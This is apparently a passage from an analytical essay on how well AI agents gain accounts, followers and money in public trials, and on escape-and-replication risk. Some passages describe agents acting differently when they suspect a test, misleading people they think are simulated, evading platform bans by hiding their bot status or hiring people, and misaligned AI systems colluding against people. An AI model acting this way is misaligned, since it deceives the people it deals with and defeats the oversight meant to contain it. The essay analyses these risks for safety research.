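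The test makes a very large effect unlikely for that model, but it could have missed a substantial one. The Village had a new goal most weeks, so four months would cover about 17 goals. If one copy had succeeded at 60% of them and the other at 40%, the totals would have been about ten and seven, and chance could easily produce a gap of three. Binksmith gives an overall impression rather than a score. The two copies also worked in the same Village, where each could benefit from what the other agents had learned.

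Other models may depend more on the scaffold. Staff have to remind the Gemini agents to look up a button's exact position before clicking it, because the agents kept making mistakes without that instruction.

Binksmith accepts that a scaffold built for one kind of work would probably do that work better. Some developers have built scaffolds for playing Pokémon, with tools that describe the game so the model doesn't have to interpret the picture. An operator who wanted donations could give an agent a tool that checks email addresses before sending and keeps a list of everyone who replied. These are ordinary features of marketing software, and they would have prevented some of the Village's worst mistakes.

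The Village's failures with email and contact lists are weak evidence about what a determined operator could achieve with the same models and better tools. But those tools would only help agents reach people, and a charity that receives a clear, truthful email can still decide that it doesn't want a benefits calculator.

### Obstacles that ability removes

Newer models are already better at completing forms, avoiding invented facts and staying on task. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in the Village's chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for the agents' digital museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet played eight matches and made eight exhibits. Tekofsky attributes the difference to Opus 4.5's more reliable and effective actions. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated that it had a phone and a budget, but GPT-5.2 had not shown this tendency by the end of 2025.

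Agents have improved unevenly. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* cites tests by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, published in early 2026. The tasks that agents could handle by looking at a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those they could handle through text. An agent may therefore be able to write a good newsletter well before it can reliably complete a sign-up page. Agents also still have trouble with memory, as when Luna forgot its attendance policy.

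If these weaknesses keep shrinking, agents should more easily get anything that depends mainly on carrying out a series of steps correctly, such as accounts on sites with light checks, working websites, published apps and rented computers. Agents should also get better at keeping what they have. Binksmith expects smarter agents to forget fewer useful things.

Better-organised agents could also get more help and money without persuading anyone new. The Village's agents failed to keep usable contact lists for donors in 2025 or cleanup volunteers in 2026. An agent with such a list could ask past donors and volunteers again.

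### Obstacles that depend on other people

Human attention is limited, and agents compete for it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues similarly that a company needs an edge over its competitors to succeed, and that an AI system can't provide one if they all have copies of it.

The same reasoning applies to newsletters. Suppose 1,000 readers each follow one newsletter. Ten newsletters would average 100 readers each, and 100 newsletters would average ten. Making all the newsletters better wouldn't change the average unless it attracted more readers.

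Cotra's reply about companies was that people working without AI may no longer be able to compete, even if no AI system gains an edge over another. Agents could similarly take readers from human writers, so the agents' combined audience might grow even while most agents had few followers.

Trust is another obstacle. Donors have to believe their money will reach the charity, and volunteers have to believe the event will take place. A capable agent can answer questions and avoid false claims, but it still needs time to build a record of keeping its promises.

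Platforms and banks may also turn an agent away for reasons unrelated to skill. Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot, and it could suspend a more capable agent for the same reason. A bank may ask for a passport, which an agent doesn't have. These rules work less well against an agent that hides what it is or pays a person to register for it.

The 2026 fundraiser used newer models but raised about a quarter as much as the first, which fits this distinction. The agents could produce more, but they still needed people to notice their work and care about it.

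### Better persuasion and greater numbers

More capable agents might still overcome some of these obstacles through persuasion. The trials have barely tested this, since most of the agents' emails to charities and journalists never arrived. A future agent could research each person, choose a cause that matters to them and keep up a conversation for months. The low response rates to the Village's emails are weak evidence of how people would respond to such an agent.

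The number of agents could matter even if persuasion doesn't improve. In a 2023 report, Kinniment and colleagues pointed out that once a system can copy itself freely, evaluators have to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years. A thousand agents with 20 different followers each would reach 20,000 people, though none would look influential by itself.

Large numbers of agents seem the more immediate concern because they require less of each agent. Models can already produce text far faster than people can read it. But when many agents compete for the same resource, they also use it up. Apple's app reviews appeared to slow in early 2026, possibly because more developers were using coding agents. If that continued, each extra submission would lengthen the wait for the others. Platforms can also respond by checking newcomers more strictly.

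For these reasons, agents' accounts and published work should grow more predictably with ability than their followers, volunteers and donors. Support from people could still grow suddenly if agents became much more persuasive, or if people grew used to dealing with them. Tests of programming or form-filling might not show either change beforehand.

### What a hundred attempts can achieve

An agent that usually fails can still succeed by trying many times. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, regardless of how the others turn out. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the agent has about a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

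This matters most when one success is enough, such as finding a host for an event or getting a contract signed. It matters less for building an audience, because 100 attempts with a 5% success rate would bring in only about five followers. Repeated attempts can also be cheap. The App Store agent spent roughly $25 on building and submitting its app, and 100 attempts at $25 each would cost $2,500.

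Bans can limit how much repeated attempts help. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance that the platform detects the agent and blocks it permanently. The other 85% of attempts fail, but the agent can try again. The agent then has about a 27% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, but only a 33% chance within 100. The extra attempts add little because a ban is twice as likely as a success and will usually come first.

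An operator might try to avoid this by opening new accounts, but the platform may link them through a shared phone number or payment card. Accounts that all depend on one Google account have a similar weakness.

Appeals to a shared audience are also not independent. If 100 appeals reach the same 20 people, and each person decides only once, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If all 100 appeals are posts on one forum and a single moderator decides whether to allow them, the chance may be as low as 5%.

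The agent's own mistakes can have the same effect. In 2023, one of METR's agents ended more than half of the tasks it didn't complete in a repetitive loop. Repeating the same faulty command 100 times is little better than trying it once. A more capable agent would be more likely to notice the failure and change its method, so it would gain more from additional attempts. A test with one attempt per task could therefore greatly understate its advantage over an older agent.

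### METR's warning from 2023

Later results supported METR's warning that its 2023 pilot offered little reassurance about the next generation of models. The best scores on the UK institute's replication tasks rose steeply over the next two years. The pilot did not show a trend, but METR has since developed a measure that does. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs.

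METR (2026) found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

Even with a clear trend, individual forecasts are difficult. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she wrote that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate had an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. The 27 hours reported in November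 was close to her original forecast, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

Time horizons are measured largely on software tasks whose answers a program can check. METR also tested models on tasks that depend more on judgement, such as designing a new evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff didn't find any of the models' designs useful. But the newest models had moved from clearly below the required standard to borderline above it in about a year.

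Records of everyday work inside AI companies also give lower figures than benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools, so those problems alone don't explain the gap.

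Performance on this work has still risen quickly. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing certain kinds of code. The benchmarks may exaggerate what agents can do at work, but by OpenAI's estimates, agents are improving there too.

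None of these measures can be used to estimate how many followers or volunteers an agent would attract. Researchers at OpenAI want the agent to finish its task and have already given it access to what it needs. An agent recruiting strangers starts without that support or access.

METR's 2023 results became outdated quickly, partly because better models and scaffolds could prevent many of the mistakes that caused the failures. The shortage of donors in 2026 had different causes, so the fundraiser's result may stay informative longer, although a change in public attitudes could make it outdated too.

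### Agents that suspect a test

By late 2025, the Village's agents often assumed they were in training or being evaluated. On New Year's Eve, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it was "Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation", though the people and websites were real. Earlier agents had made almost the opposite mistake, occasionally planning to attend events in person.

When an agent passes a test of ability, it matters little whether the agent believed the outcome was real, as the App Store researchers argued. A failure is less informative, because the agent might have tried harder if it had believed the outcome was real.

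Results about what agents choose to do are the most likely to depend on whether the agents think they are being tested. An agent that thinks researchers are watching may avoid taking extra resources, and one that thinks the people it deals with are simulated may care less about misleading them, so these beliefs could make behavior better or worse. The low rates of unprompted resource-seeking in the Village and in laboratory tests are therefore weaker evidence about agents that believe nobody is watching.

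This suspicion will be hard to prevent because the Village and the App Store researchers publish detailed records, which future agents may come across during training or while searching the web.

### Assuming that every model can escape

Narayanan thinks safety measures shouldn't depend on whether a model can pass tests of escape and replication. In his conversation with Cotra, he recommends assuming that every model can escape and reproduce itself, partly as a precaution. He also worries that measures meant to prevent a dangerous situation could fail all at once, before people have experienced a milder version. If weak models spread first, people can develop defences gradually, much as an immune system does.

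The Village offers small examples of how people might learn from agents' mistakes. Clumsy agents sent unwanted emails and promotional posts, which did little lasting harm. Forum moderators objected, and staff introduced an approval rule.

Cotra doubts that defences will always keep up. She points out that misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, might cooperate against people. If they did, people couldn't rely on some AI systems to control others. There may also be no period when people can learn from weak, clumsy agents. A company could develop a very capable system mainly through internal use and simulations, then release it into a world that had dealt only with much weaker ones.

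Narayanan accepts that his position assumes there will be warning signs. He thinks that if none appeared, the most likely reason would be that people hadn't been measuring the right things. He and Cotra agree that companies should disclose more about how they use AI internally, partly because this could reveal a sudden change before it reached everyone else.

If Narayanan's assumption is right, researchers should pay more attention to the defences that agents meet. He would like regular contests like the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ended in 2016. In that contest, automated systems had to defend complex software against automated attacks within seconds.

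A website could run a comparable test on its sign-up process by inviting researchers to send agents built on each new generation of models. It could record how many agents got accounts, how many attempts each account took and how long it lasted. A gradual rise in successful registrations would give the site time to respond, as Narayanan expects. A jump from almost none to almost all between two generations would look more like the situation that worries Cotra.
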